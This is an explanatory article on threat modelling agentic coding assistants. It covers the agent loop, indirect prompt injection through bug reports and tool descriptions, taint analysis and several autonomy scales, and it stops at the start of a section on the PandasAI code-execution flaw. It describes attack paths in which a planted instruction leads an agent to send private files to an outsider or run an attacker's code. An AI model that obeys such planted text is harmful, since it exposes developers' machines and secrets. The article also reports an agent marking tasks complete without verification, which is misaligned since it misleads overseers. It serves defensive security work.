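# Threat modelling an agentic coding assistant with workflow maps, autonomy levels and taint tracing

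## How a coding agent works and what tainted data means

An agentic coding assistant, or coding agent, is a language model that uses tools to write code for a user, run it, read the result and revise the code. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent mode of the Cursor editor are examples. Earlier coding tools only suggested a line or a function, but a coding agent can also install packages, edit files across a project, run the tests and push its changes to a shared repository. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, many developers let their agents do all this with automatic approval on and with the developer's full permissions.

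An agent with those permissions also reads a lot of text the developer did not write. If an outsider can plant text that the agent follows, the outsider gains some control over the developer's machine. Security teams analyse this risk with two techniques that predate language models. They use threat modelling to map a system and look for places where an attacker could misuse it, and taint analysis to trace untrusted data through a program to the operations it could affect.

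### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login bug that someone has reported in the project's public issue tracker. The agent's language model can only take in text and produce text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer.

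The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of the sandbox (the isolated environment that limits what commands can read, write and contact), any standing guidance from the user, the current working directory and, last, the developer's request. The model responds with either a final message or a proposed tool call. Here it would probably propose fetching the bug report. The harness then fetches the report, appends its text to the context and runs the model again.

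The model might next propose reading the file that handles logins, and then running the project's tests. Each time, the harness carries out the action and returns the output to the model, which may be source code, a list of failed tests or an error message. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness runs the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a request to fix an authentication bug, which also includes a code-style error and a third test run before the final commit. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and it stops when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

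Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Each prompt in Codex normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. The bug report from the first tool call is therefore still in the input when the model chooses a command much later. Once the conversation passes a length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that preserves the model's understanding of what has happened. A planted instruction could plausibly be reworded in that process and still influence the model. The sandbox that Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

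### Prompt injection

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The developer's request, the source code and the bug report reach it as one sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), and its output depends on the whole sequence. Many other programs can keep instructions and data separate. A web application, for example, can send a database a fixed query and pass the visitor's search term separately, so that the database treats the term as a value whatever it contains. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* identifies the root cause of prompt injection as language models' lack of separation between the control plane (what directs the system) and the data plane (what the system works on).

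Codex labels its inputs. Each item in the opening prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results have their own type. The roles indicate how much weight the model should give each item, but they don't prevent it from following a command buried in a bug report. Training can make that less likely but can't rule it out. The task adds to the difficulty, because a developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants it to act on the report. A request to restore the old login behaviour and a request to send a private file to a stranger may appear in the same paragraph, written in the same style.

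In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt intended to get past the model's safety training. NVIDIA considers the impact usually limited because it seldom reaches beyond the attacker's own session. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. The victim types an innocent request and may never see the planted text. According to OWASP, a coding agent can encounter such text in issue reports, comments on proposed code changes, documentation, package release notes, web pages and error output. Instructions in documentation may be invisible to a human reader.

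According to NVIDIA, a practical attack requires two conditions: the attacker can get data into the system, and that data can trigger a harmful effect downstream. If a chatbot without sensitive tools reads a planted page, the main risk is that it misinforms its user. An agent that runs commands but reads only text from people the developer already trusts gives an outsider no way to supply data. The bug fix meets both conditions, since anyone with an account on the tracker can write the report and running code is part of the job. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* describes much the same conditions for coding assistants in general: outside material poisons the context, and the developer's elevated privileges can let the resulting command reach production systems.

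If the two conditions hold, an attack path exists, which is enough reason for a security team to examine it. An attack may still fail because the model ignores the planted text or the developer refuses the command.

### Threat modelling and trust boundaries

In threat modelling, a team looks for such paths by asking three questions about its software, namely what it is building, what can go wrong with it, and what it will do about it. To answer the first, analysts usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that interact with the software, the processes that handle data, the stores where data is kept, and arrows for the data that passes between them.

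The analysts then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or authority passes between parties they trust to different degrees. A login form on a public website sits on a trust boundary because visitors can type anything into it, and the code that receives their input can read the customer database. For every arrow that crosses a boundary, the analysts ask what the less trusted side could send and what that could cause.

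OWASP's diagram for coding agents shows the agent alongside a developer who grants permissions, repository content that outsiders can write, the company that hosts the model, the MCP servers, and the automated build and deployment system, which may hold secrets belonging to the whole organisation. Even a small bug fix crosses several of the boundaries between these parties and systems. The agent reads the bug report from the public tracker, sends code and context to the model's host, and runs commands with the developer's authority. A workflow map is a data-flow diagram of such a task, showing its steps, data stores, tools and people.

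Gumbley and Ryan advise teams to include their coding assistants explicitly in threat-modelling exercises. The main obstacle is that an agent chooses many of the paths through its workflow as it runs, whereas in a conventional application a programmer has fixed them in the code. NVIDIA grades this freedom in four autonomy levels.

### Taint analysis in ordinary programs

A data-flow diagram shows where doubtful data comes in, and taint analysis shows how far it travels. The following program takes the name of a report from a web form and prints the report on the server:

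```
1  name    := form_field("report")
2  path    := "reports/" + name
3  command := "print " + path
4  run_shell(command)
```

Line 4 passes the finished text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The programmer expected a file name, but some characters have a special meaning in a shell, and a visitor could use them to make the server run a different command. GitHub's *Command built from user-controlled sources*, which documents an automated check for this flaw, rates its security severity at 9.8 out of 10.

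The form field on line 1 is a source, a place where the program takes in data that an outsider may have written. GitHub's introduction to automated code analysis, *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, lists web request parameters and command-line arguments as typical sources. The shell call on line 4 is a sink, an action that can do harm if an outsider influences it. Lines 2 and 3 propagate the taint because each builds a new value from a tainted one.

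The theory behind this comes from work on secrecy. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, wanted to guarantee that information in a secret file could not reach an unclassified one through any sequence of operations. In her model every object, such as a file or a variable, belongs to a security class. The expression A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of any result that combines two inputs. If a program computes a value from the objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the step is secure only when

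class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning argued that the classes of any consistent system form a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a least upper bound, which here is the lowest class that data from both may flow into. The operator ⊕ gives that class. The flow relation must also be transitive, so if a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it must also be allowed to copy a to c. A sequence of secure operations is therefore itself secure, and an analyst can check a long program one operation at a time.

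The smallest useful lattice has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and forbids flow from confidential to unconfidential. Taint analysis uses the same structure but replaces confidential with untrusted and unconfidential with trusted. On line 2 of the printing program, `path` becomes untrusted because trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted. The same rule makes `command` untrusted on line 3. The shell should accept only trusted text, so line 4 violates the flow relation.

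Information can also move without being copied. Denning's example is the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of an assignment.

The printing program would contain an implicit flow if the programmer replaced lines 2 and 3 with a test that runs one fixed command when the visitor types "monthly". The visitor would still decide whether the command runs, even though none of their characters would reach the shell. This version is much safer than the original if the fixed command is harmless. Outside text can influence a coding agent in the same way, but with far fewer limits on the outcome. For example, a bug report can lead a model to delete a directory even if the report doesn't contain the deletion command.

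### Checks before and during a run

Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a check simple enough to run in the analysis phase of most compilers, before the program itself runs. A compiler can examine every branch, including those a particular run will skip, so it can account for implicit flows. The check does not slow the finished program. However, the programmer must declare the security classes in advance, and the check cannot verify flows that the program text leaves unspecified, such as those that arise when a faulty language implementation lets a program write past the end of an array.

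Run-time tracking, or dynamic taint analysis, follows the marks while the program runs. The scripting language Perl has a mode that marks command-line arguments, environment variables and file input as tainted and bars them from commands that invoke a shell. An equivalent rule for form fields would stop the printing program at line 4.

*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) extended the idea to programs whose source code the analyst does not have. Their tool, TaintCheck, ran a program inside an emulator and recorded which input each tainted byte of memory came from. Newsome and Song had to decide which inputs to taint, how taint should spread, and which uses of tainted data should raise an alarm. In their tests, TaintCheck raised no false alarms on its default settings, but the unoptimised prototype slowed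 servers by a factor of 1.5 to 40.

A tracker of this type has trouble with implicit flows, because a statement that does not run leaves nothing to track. Denning works through a short program that shows the problem:

```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose a is tainted. If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and unmarked. The last line then sets b to true but doesn't mark it, because the condition it tests is unmarked. If a is false, c becomes true and is marked, but the last line does nothing, so b stays false and unmarked. In both cases b ends up equal to a, and the tracker treats b as clean. Newsome and Song deliberately left this kind of flow out of TaintCheck, which ignored the processor flags that record the outcome of comparisons. They reasoned that untrusted data influences these flags in normal operation.

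Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley call a missed flow of this kind undertainting in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*. Overtainting is the opposite error, in which the tracker marks a value that does not come from any source. Fixing undertainting often causes overtainting. Their example is tcpdump, a network monitor that uses the first byte of a packet to look up the right printing routine in a table. A tracker that checks only whether the table's contents are tainted will miss attacks on similar code in which an outsider chooses where the lookup reads. If the tracker also taints every value retrieved with a tainted index, it raises an alarm on nearly every ordinary run of tcpdump.

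The basic rules add taint marks but never remove them, so over a long run more and more values become tainted and the marks carry less information. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread. To remove a mark, an analyst needs a reason to think that the outsider no longer controls the value. For example, a number minus itself is zero whatever the input was. In the printing program, the analyst could treat `name` as clean if the program compared it with a list of existing reports before line 2 and rejected anything not on the list. This check is a simple form of sanitisation, which means filtering or rewriting data to remove what could do harm. If the filter is weaker than the analyst believes, removing the mark produces undertainting.

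Security researchers now apply the same vocabulary to agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, observe that one research field calls a passage an agent retrieves "context" and another calls it a "taint source". The vocabulary fits well at the two ends of the path, where the issue tracker is a source and the shell tool is a sink, but much less well in between. TaintCheck could apply a rule to the operands of each instruction. When a model reads a bug report along with twenty trusted files and then proposes a command, no comparable rule determines which of those texts the command depends on.

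NVIDIA's version of taint tracing marks the whole execution flow as tainted once untrusted data enters it, so it doesn't need such a rule. From then on, it either blocks each sensitive tool or requires a person to reauthorise its use. Within a single run, this prevents undertainting as long as the team has identified every untrusted source and every sensitive tool, but it causes heavy overtainting. After reading one public bug report, the agent in the example could not run the project's tests without somebody's approval, even if the report had no effect on that step. Research systems such as FIDES and NeuroTaint try to track more selectively how untrusted data spreads through an agent's run.

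## NVIDIA's four autonomy levels and the scales based on human approval

To trace untrusted data through a workflow, a security team needs to know which steps can follow the one that reads it. With an agent, that depends on how much choice the designers have left to the model. In February 2025, NVIDIA published a scale for this autonomy, with levels numbered 0 to 3. NVIDIA's *Managing the Risk of Autonomous AI Agents During Mid-Workflow Failures*, a product page from July 2026, uses the same levels.

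Several other groups have proposed their own scales, most of which grade how closely a person supervises the agent. "Level 3" therefore means little without the name of the scale. A coding agent is at level 3 on NVIDIA's scale whether its user approves every command or leaves it running unattended.

### Levels 0 to 3

At level 0, a request leads to one call to one model. A developer who pastes a bug report into a chat window and asks for an explanation is using a level 0 system, provided the model has no tools.

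At level 1, a request triggers several model calls in an order that doesn't depend on the user's input or the models' output. For example, a service might fetch each new bug report, have one model summarise it, have another translate the summary, and file the result.

Level 2 adds choices at points the designer has fixed in advance. A model might classify the report as a duplicate, a question or a bug, and send it down one of three branches. NVIDIA puts most LLM routers, which pick the model or tool that will handle a request, at this level. The workflow is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows never lead back to an earlier step. The team can draw every branch beforehand, but can't know which one a particular report will take until the workflow runs.

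At level 3, the model decides whether, when and how to call tools or other models. It can revise its own plan, and it decides when to return control to the user. An agent that fixes a login bug works this way. The graph now contains a loop, which is why NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* places Cursor and similar agents at level 3.

The number of possible paths grows quickly along the scale. A chain has one path. Three successive two-way choices give at most 2³ = 8. An agent that makes ten free choices among five tools has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, and if it can stop after any of those choices, the total is 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and each extra call multiplies the number of sequences by five. These figures are too low because they count only tool names. A shell tool accepts any command, so two runs with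 the same sequence of tools can do different things.

Level 2 workflows can also have many paths. Twenty two-way choices give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, a finite number but too many to review by hand. A team that only wants to know whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous tool doesn't have to list them. It can follow the arrows forward from each untrusted source and note which tools they reach. In a graph without loops, this usually rules out some tools, because data cannot affect a step that has already run. In an agent's loop, the arrows lead to every tool, because the agent can return to any of them after reading the untrusted text. The search is still quick, but it shows only that anything the agent reads could affect anything it does next.

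A loop can also let an attack succeed when it would otherwise have failed. *From Prompts to Pwns*, an NVIDIA conference talk (Lynch and Harang, 2025), shows an agent trying to install a stand-in for a malicious package. The first attempt fails because the package name is slightly wrong. The agent reads the error message, corrects the name and tries again. A fixed chain with no step for handling errors would have stopped after the first failure.

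### Autonomy and the risk in the tools

NVIDIA says that a higher autonomy level makes a system less predictable, so the team has more trouble working out what untrusted data could do. A higher level does not in itself mean a higher risk, which NVIDIA says comes mostly from the tools. NVIDIA treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority to act, or if it changes something physical. Its examples include completing a purchase, sending an email and setting a thermostat.

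A level 3 system can therefore be fairly safe. Suppose an agent can only browse freely through a library's public documentation and write a summary. It may mislead its readers, but it can't do much more harm than that if somebody checks the summary before acting on it. A fixed workflow can also be dangerous. The data-analysis library PandasAI ran its steps in a set order, and Lynch and Harang describe a flaw that let an attacker run code on its host.

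Coding agents are risky both because their loops make them unpredictable and because most of their tools use the developer's authority. The shell and the package installer are clearly sensitive. A tool that only reads files is also sensitive if some of the files are private.

More recent evidence fits NVIDIA's claim about tools. In July 2026 NVIDIA reported on six months of work by its AI Red Team, which had assessed agents ranging from simple interactive coding tools to assistants that run continuously. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it typically found the same weaknesses regardless of the framework or harness:

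- no access control on the agent itself
- tools that could run arbitrary code
- no limits on outgoing network traffic
- secrets that the agent could read in plain text.

None of these depends on whether the workflow branches or loops. However, the finding comes from the company that proposed the scale, so it isn't independent support.

NVIDIA doesn't completely separate autonomy from risk either. The post that introduced the levels also describes levels 1 and 2 as slightly riskier than level 0, and says that keeping an attacker's data out of the tools becomes significantly harder with each level. These statements are compatible if autonomy matters mainly in combination with tools. If an agent has a dangerous tool, each higher level makes it harder to show that an outsider cannot influence how the agent uses it. The level matters much less if the agent has no such tool.

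The AI company Hugging Face has a scale for smolagents, its software library for building agents, that combines the risks of tool use and the complexity of the program's flow in a single grade. NVIDIA accepts that this gives a quick judgement of a whole system, but prefers to assess the two separately for detailed threat modelling. Separate assessments are useful because a team can often change one part without the other, by removing a dangerous tool or reordering the workflow.

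### The taint rule and the recommended controls

NVIDIA's taint rule, which Lynch and Harang shorten to "Once tainted, always untrusted," marks every model and tool downstream of untrusted data as tainted, along with everything they produce or do.

At level 1, whether a step is tainted depends on the order of the steps. For example, a service might fetch a public bug report, have a model summarise it, and restart a test server using an administrator's password. If the restart comes last, it is tainted. If the restart doesn't need anything from the report, the designer can move it to the beginning, where the report cannot influence it.

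Level 2 needs more care. A designer might create one branch for public reports, without sensitive tools, and another for reports from staff. This works if the program chooses the branch based on the sender's verified account. If a model chooses the branch after reading the report, an outsider may be able to write a report that makes it choose the wrong one, so the rule marks both branches as tainted.

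The table below lists the controls that NVIDIA recommends. Which of them a system needs depends largely on how sensitive its tools are.

| Level | Shape of the workflow | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | Standard security for a programming interface |
| 1 | A fixed chain | Trace the data flows by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data stays out of sensitive tools |
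| 2 | Branches without loops | List the data flows, find those that may carry untrusted data, look for ways to isolate or sanitise that data, and consider manual approval of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Loops | Trace taint, sanitise all potentially untrusted data, and consider manual approval of sensitive actions |

The advice for level 3 seems to contradict another statement in the same post, that taint tracing at level 3 is "almost intractable" in the general case. The two statements make sense together if they refer to work at different times. Before a run, the team would have to consider every sequence of steps the agent might take, and there are millions of them even in the small example with five tools. During the run there is only one sequence, the one the agent is actually following. The harness can watch it and keep a single mark:

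```
tainted := false
for each tool call the model proposes:
    if tainted and the tool is sensitive:
        skip the call unless a person approves it
    carry out the call, if not skipped
    if the result may contain an outsider's text:
        tainted := true
```

Over ten steps the harness makes ten checks, however many other sequences were possible. NVIDIA calls this time-of-use taint tracing.

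A run that uses an unvetted MCP server should start out tainted. Lynch and Harang list MCP tool descriptions among the inputs an attacker might control, and a harness usually puts these descriptions into the context before the model proposes anything.

The mark also has to persist after the run ends. Suppose the agent reads a planted bug report and saves a note about the project to its long-term memory. If the next session starts with a clean mark and reads the note as trusted, the attacker may still influence the agent without any taint to show it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences for agent memory filter entries when the agent writes them, but do not follow them into later sessions. A harness could address this by storing the mark with the note. Files that the agent writes during a tainted run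 need the same treatment.

NVIDIA's table is stricter than the text around it. In the text, NVIDIA says that teams at level 3 should sanitise untrusted data when the agent retrieves it and consider taint tracing if possible. If they can do neither, they can require approval for every potentially sensitive tool as a last resort. For coding agents, this order relies heavily on sanitisation. Jha and colleagues point out that a filter has to separate instructions from data, and that software documentation legitimately contains instructions such as installation commands. Marking the whole run as tainted doesn't require separating the two.

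Teams can also avoid level 3 for some tasks. Sorting incoming bug reports doesn't need a loop, although fixing a bug usually does because the agent has to react to the test results. In its later post on developer tools, NVIDIA says the safest approach is to restrict autonomy as much as possible and use predefined workflows. Where a task needs more freedom, NVIDIA strongly recommends human approval for sensitive commands. For agents that must run without oversight, it recommends a separate virtual machine with limited access to the network and company data.

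### Scales that grade the person's role

Adding an approval step to a coding agent doesn't change its level on NVIDIA's scale, because the agent's workflow still contains a loop. Other scales make human involvement the main criterion. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They say developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. As an example, they describe how one agent could behave at five levels with the same model, tools, computer and research request.

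At L1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant who gives feedback and direction but may be unable to take control directly. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent consults them only when it can't resolve an obstacle, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs their agreement. At L5 the user is an observer with access to the activity logs and an emergency off switch.

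Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. The available tools can limit agency, so an agent that can only use a calculator has little of it, but the agent has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools but less autonomy because it regularly stops to ask for feedback. NVIDIA similarly separates tools from workflow, but it measures autonomy by the workflow's possible paths, whereas Feng and colleagues measure it by the user's involvement.

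Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an L4 grade doesn't guarantee that a human approves anything. They also ask how an agent can reliably identify actions consequential enough to need approval. A planted instruction might cause the model to classify a dangerous action as routine, which is a good reason to have the harness determine when approval is required. They also worry that disengaged users will approve requests without much thought.

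One application they propose is an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent gets a new tool or environment, because either can change how the agent interacts with its user. That could become burdensome for coding agents, whose users may connect new tools through MCP at any time.

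*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services, grades both an agent's permissions and its independence. It illustrates its four scopes with an agent that schedules meetings. In scope 1, the agent can look at calendars and suggest a time, but a person has to make the booking. In scope 2, the agent can make the booking after a person approves. In scope 3, a person starts the task and the agent books the meeting without further approval. In scope 4, the agent notices from the summary of an earlier meeting that people agreed to meet, and arranges the meeting without being asked.

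AWS also says that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, but its scopes raise both together, from none to limited, high and full. No scope exactly fits a coding agent that has a shell but needs approval for every command, because its agency is high and its autonomy is low. Scope 2 is the closest match because it requires approval for all consequential actions. The same agent would move to scope 3 if the developer started it and let it finish the task alone.

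### Jha and colleagues' six levels for software work

Jha and colleagues designed their scale specifically for software development. It is part of a survey of 142 studies on the security of vibe coding, building software mainly by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. They define each level by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves |
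|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| L1 | Writes pieces of code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each piece into the project |
| L2 | Proposes edits across several files | Each set of changes |
| L3 | Runs commands and tests, installs packages and uses outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished outcome, such as a pull request |
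| L5 | Starts maintenance and improvement work on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

The main security changes come at L3 and L4. At L3 the agent starts to carry out actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 people no longer approve each step, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the work.

Jha and colleagues rated the worst consequence of 21 threats at each level, on a scale from 1 (a bad suggestion that a person still has to accept) to 4 (harm to production systems or users). Prompt injection gets a 2 at L2, a 3 at L3 and a 4 at L4. Insecure code written without any attacker gets a 2 at both L2 and L3, then a 4 at L4. The two differ at L3 because planted text can turn directly into a command once an agent has a shell, whereas bad code does most of its damage after deployment. At L4, every threat on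 the list can reach production. These ratings are the survey team's own judgments of worst cases and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

### Permission and earned autonomy

An organisation can't decide how much freedom to give an agent just from a grade that describes how the agent currently works. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, propose a procedure for that decision in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They grade each system on its capability level, from C1 to C5, which describes what it could do, and its allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, which describes what the organisation lets it do. They put the most advanced coding tools at C4, meaning these tools can plan and complete open-ended work from a stated goal.

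The capability level sets an upper limit on the allowed level. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the allowed level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application needs a redesign. At A1 a person starts every task and the agent handles one at a time. At A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action must have human approval, be reversible or have some other means of limiting harm. At A4 people set the goal and constraints beforehand but don't approve individual actions. At A5 the agent acts under policies that the organisation has authorised in advance.

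The company applied this procedure to two systems and held both one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, since a badly supervised repair job could corrupt other data pipelines. The second answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It was capable of C3, but the company restricted it to giving advice at A2 because mistakes with physical equipment are often irreversible and can endanger people. These cases show that reviewers can use the procedure on real systems, but not that it prevented any harm, because the paper doesn't compare them with systems the company graded in another way.

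Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as an example of reversible actions, and commands to an industrial chemical process as an example of irreversible ones. But a coding agent's own actions vary in reversibility. A team can undo a commit, but it can't recall a private file that a command has sent to a stranger. Even a commit can have permanent effects if pushing it starts an automated build with access to the organisation's secrets. A security team should therefore assess reversibility separately for each sink.

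In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose that an organisation grant an agent a level of autonomy for a particular kind of task only with evidence from the agent's record. The levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys changes within a policy. At L2, an agent may edit code and hand it back without approval of each step, provided it has verified each claim that a task is finished or flagged that claim as unverified. An agent would automatically lose its level if its results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

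Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose that at least 95% of an agent's completion claims should be verified before it reaches L3. They analysed 45 real sessions with a coding agent, in which 42.2% of these claims were verified. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing code, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim. They also estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

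The sessions all came from one developer using one product, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The prototype also detected only that a check had run, and counted a failed test as proof. A more basic limitation for threat modelling is that none of the proposed measures tests how the agent responds to planted instructions. They mostly cover whether the agent did its work properly and left a reliable record, so an agent could meet every target on ordinary tasks and still follow malicious instructions in a bug report.

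The study found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records from 16 of the 45 sessions, including records of the agent's own messages and the arguments it passed to tools. This is directly relevant to taint because, as Lynch and Harang warn, an attacker can use whatever the model can see. If a real credential is already in the context, an attacker who plants text there needs only a way to send the credential out.

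### One coding agent on two scales

In the login bug example, the developer at first watches the session and approves each command the agent runs. The agent is at level 3 on NVIDIA's scale because the model uses each result to choose its next step. The number is coincidentally the same on the scale by Jha and colleagues, where the agent is at L3 because it runs commands and a person approves each one.

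The developer then turns on automatic approval, lets the agent work overnight and reviews its pull request in the morning. NVIDIA's grade stays at 3, but the grade from Jha and colleagues rises to L4, even though the model, the tools and the bug report may be unchanged.

NVIDIA's scale is more useful for choosing a method of analysis. In both arrangements the team can't list the agent's paths beforehand, so it needs to mark untrusted data during the run or keep dangerous tools away from the agent. The scale by Jha and colleagues is better for working out how far damage could spread and which human check might still stop it.

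Suppose the bug report contains a planted instruction to send a private file to an outsider's server. The supervising developer could refuse the command, though people don't always read what they approve. With automatic approval on, the assistant could have sent the file by morning. The pull request might contain only a correct fix for the login bug, in which case even a careful code review would not reveal the command. Review would be more useful against a planted back door, because that would be in the code.

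Neither grade depends on where the agent's data comes from. The overnight agent would still be at level 3 and L4 if it worked only on reports from trusted colleagues, inside a sandbox with no network access and no secrets. An outsider would then have much less opportunity to influence it and much less to gain. The team has to list the sources and sinks in its own workflow to find such differences.

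## The PandasAI vulnerability in a workflow with fixed steps

PandasAI is an open-source Python library that answers questions about tables of data. When a user asks which five countries had the highest sales, a language model writes a short Python program and the library runs it. In 2024 NVIDIA's red team reported that a person who could type a question could also run their own code on the computer hosting the library. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2024-12366. *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

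The model had almost no influence over the order of the steps, so the case is a useful test of NVIDIA's claim that the risk comes mostly from the tools.

### The map of the workflow

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a routine evaluation of an internal analytics workflow. Each question passed through five steps before the user got an answer. The attacker could supply only the question, so the attack had to get through all five steps in a single message.

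| Step | Normal purpose | What the attack had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Topic check | A model decides whether the question is on a permitted topic | Get the request approved |
| Extraction | A model fills in two variables, one for the data and one for the plot | Carry the attacker's text forward in a variable |
| Code generation | A model writes Python to answer the question | Make the model return the attacker's code |
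| Filter | The library rejects code that uses forbidden operations | Reach a forbidden function anyway |
| Execution | The Python interpreter runs the code inside the application | Run a command on the host |

The application then turned the result into a reply in ordinary language.

This map has an obvious trust boundary at the top, where a user's question enters the application. It has another between the generated code and the interpreter, because the interpreter has all the application's privileges and the code may not be safe to run with them. PandasAI's design did too little to protect this second boundary. According to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the library implicitly trusted any code its agent generated and executed.

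### The autonomy level and the retry loop

The steps look like a level 1 chain on NVIDIA's scale. But if a model can stop the request at the topic check, its output determines whether the later calls happen, which fits the definition of level 2 better.

Retries add more branches. According to *Getting started with the Library*, the manual for PandasAI version 2, the library by default calls the model again to correct errors in the generated code, up to three times. On the map, this is an arrow from execution back to code generation, and loops are the defining feature of autonomy level 3.

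This loop has a limit, however, so an analyst can unroll it. If the application kept the default setting, the code could run at most four times. Drawing those four attempts in sequence, each with an exit for success, gives a graph with no cycle. Ignoring rejections by the filter, the graph has six paths: one where the topic check refuses the question, four that end in a successful attempt, and one where all four attempts fail. The workflow therefore stays at level 2.

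Without the limit, the graph would contain a true cycle. Even then, the model could not choose a different tool or decide to look something up first, so the workflow would still not meet NVIDIA's description of level 3.

There are only six paths, but each successful one includes a step that runs whatever Python the model has written. That code can read files, start other programs and contain its own loops. The autonomy level describes only the arrows between steps, not what can happen within a step, so a low level gave little protection here.

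### From the question to the interpreter

Anyone with access to the chat can write the question, so it starts out tainted. The topic check and the extraction step both work from it, and their outputs are tainted too. The model that writes the code then combines the question with the developer's instructions and some information about the table. In Denning's notation,

class(code) = class(question) ⊕ class(instructions) ⊕ class(table).

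The question is untrusted, so the code is untrusted, even if the other two inputs are reliable. The interpreter should accept only trusted code, but the flow breaks that rule at the last step.

In general, a model's output is untrusted whenever any of its input is. In NVIDIA's attack, the model returned code that the attacker had supplied, much as the printing program in the first section passed a visitor's text to the shell. Developers can easily overlook this rule because generated code doesn't look like user input, they chose the model and wrote its instructions, and most of the programs it produces are harmless. NVIDIA advises them to treat generated code with the same caution as anything a user types.

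The attacker in this direct prompt injection is the user. The generated code ran in the application's own environment, so on a shared server one user's question could harm all the other users. The risk is much lower if an analyst runs PandasAI on a laptop and asks all the questions, since the only person who can attack through the chat already controls the machine.

The table may be a second source, and it would matter even on that laptop. By default, version 2 sent the model five anonymised samples from the data. Anonymising them doesn't necessarily remove an instruction that someone has written into a cell. OSV's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes an earlier flaw in a PandasAI component that generates synthetic data. An attacker could create a table that described a program in English, and the component would generate the program and run it. NVIDIA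 attacked a different component, so this flaw doesn't prove that the five samples were exploitable, but it is a good reason to mark the table as a source if outsiders can contribute to it.

Other software has the same flow. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites a study that found 12 remote code execution flaws in six frameworks for building applications on language models. Such flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The study also tested 51 applications and found 16 vulnerable to this kind of attack. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories that involve packages for language models. Code injection was the most common type of weakness, with 24 occurrences, and the analysis found no type of implementation weakness specific to language models. So the sinks predate language models, and *Mitigating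 Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) suggests that models may be a new source of untrusted input to them.

### Why the filter failed

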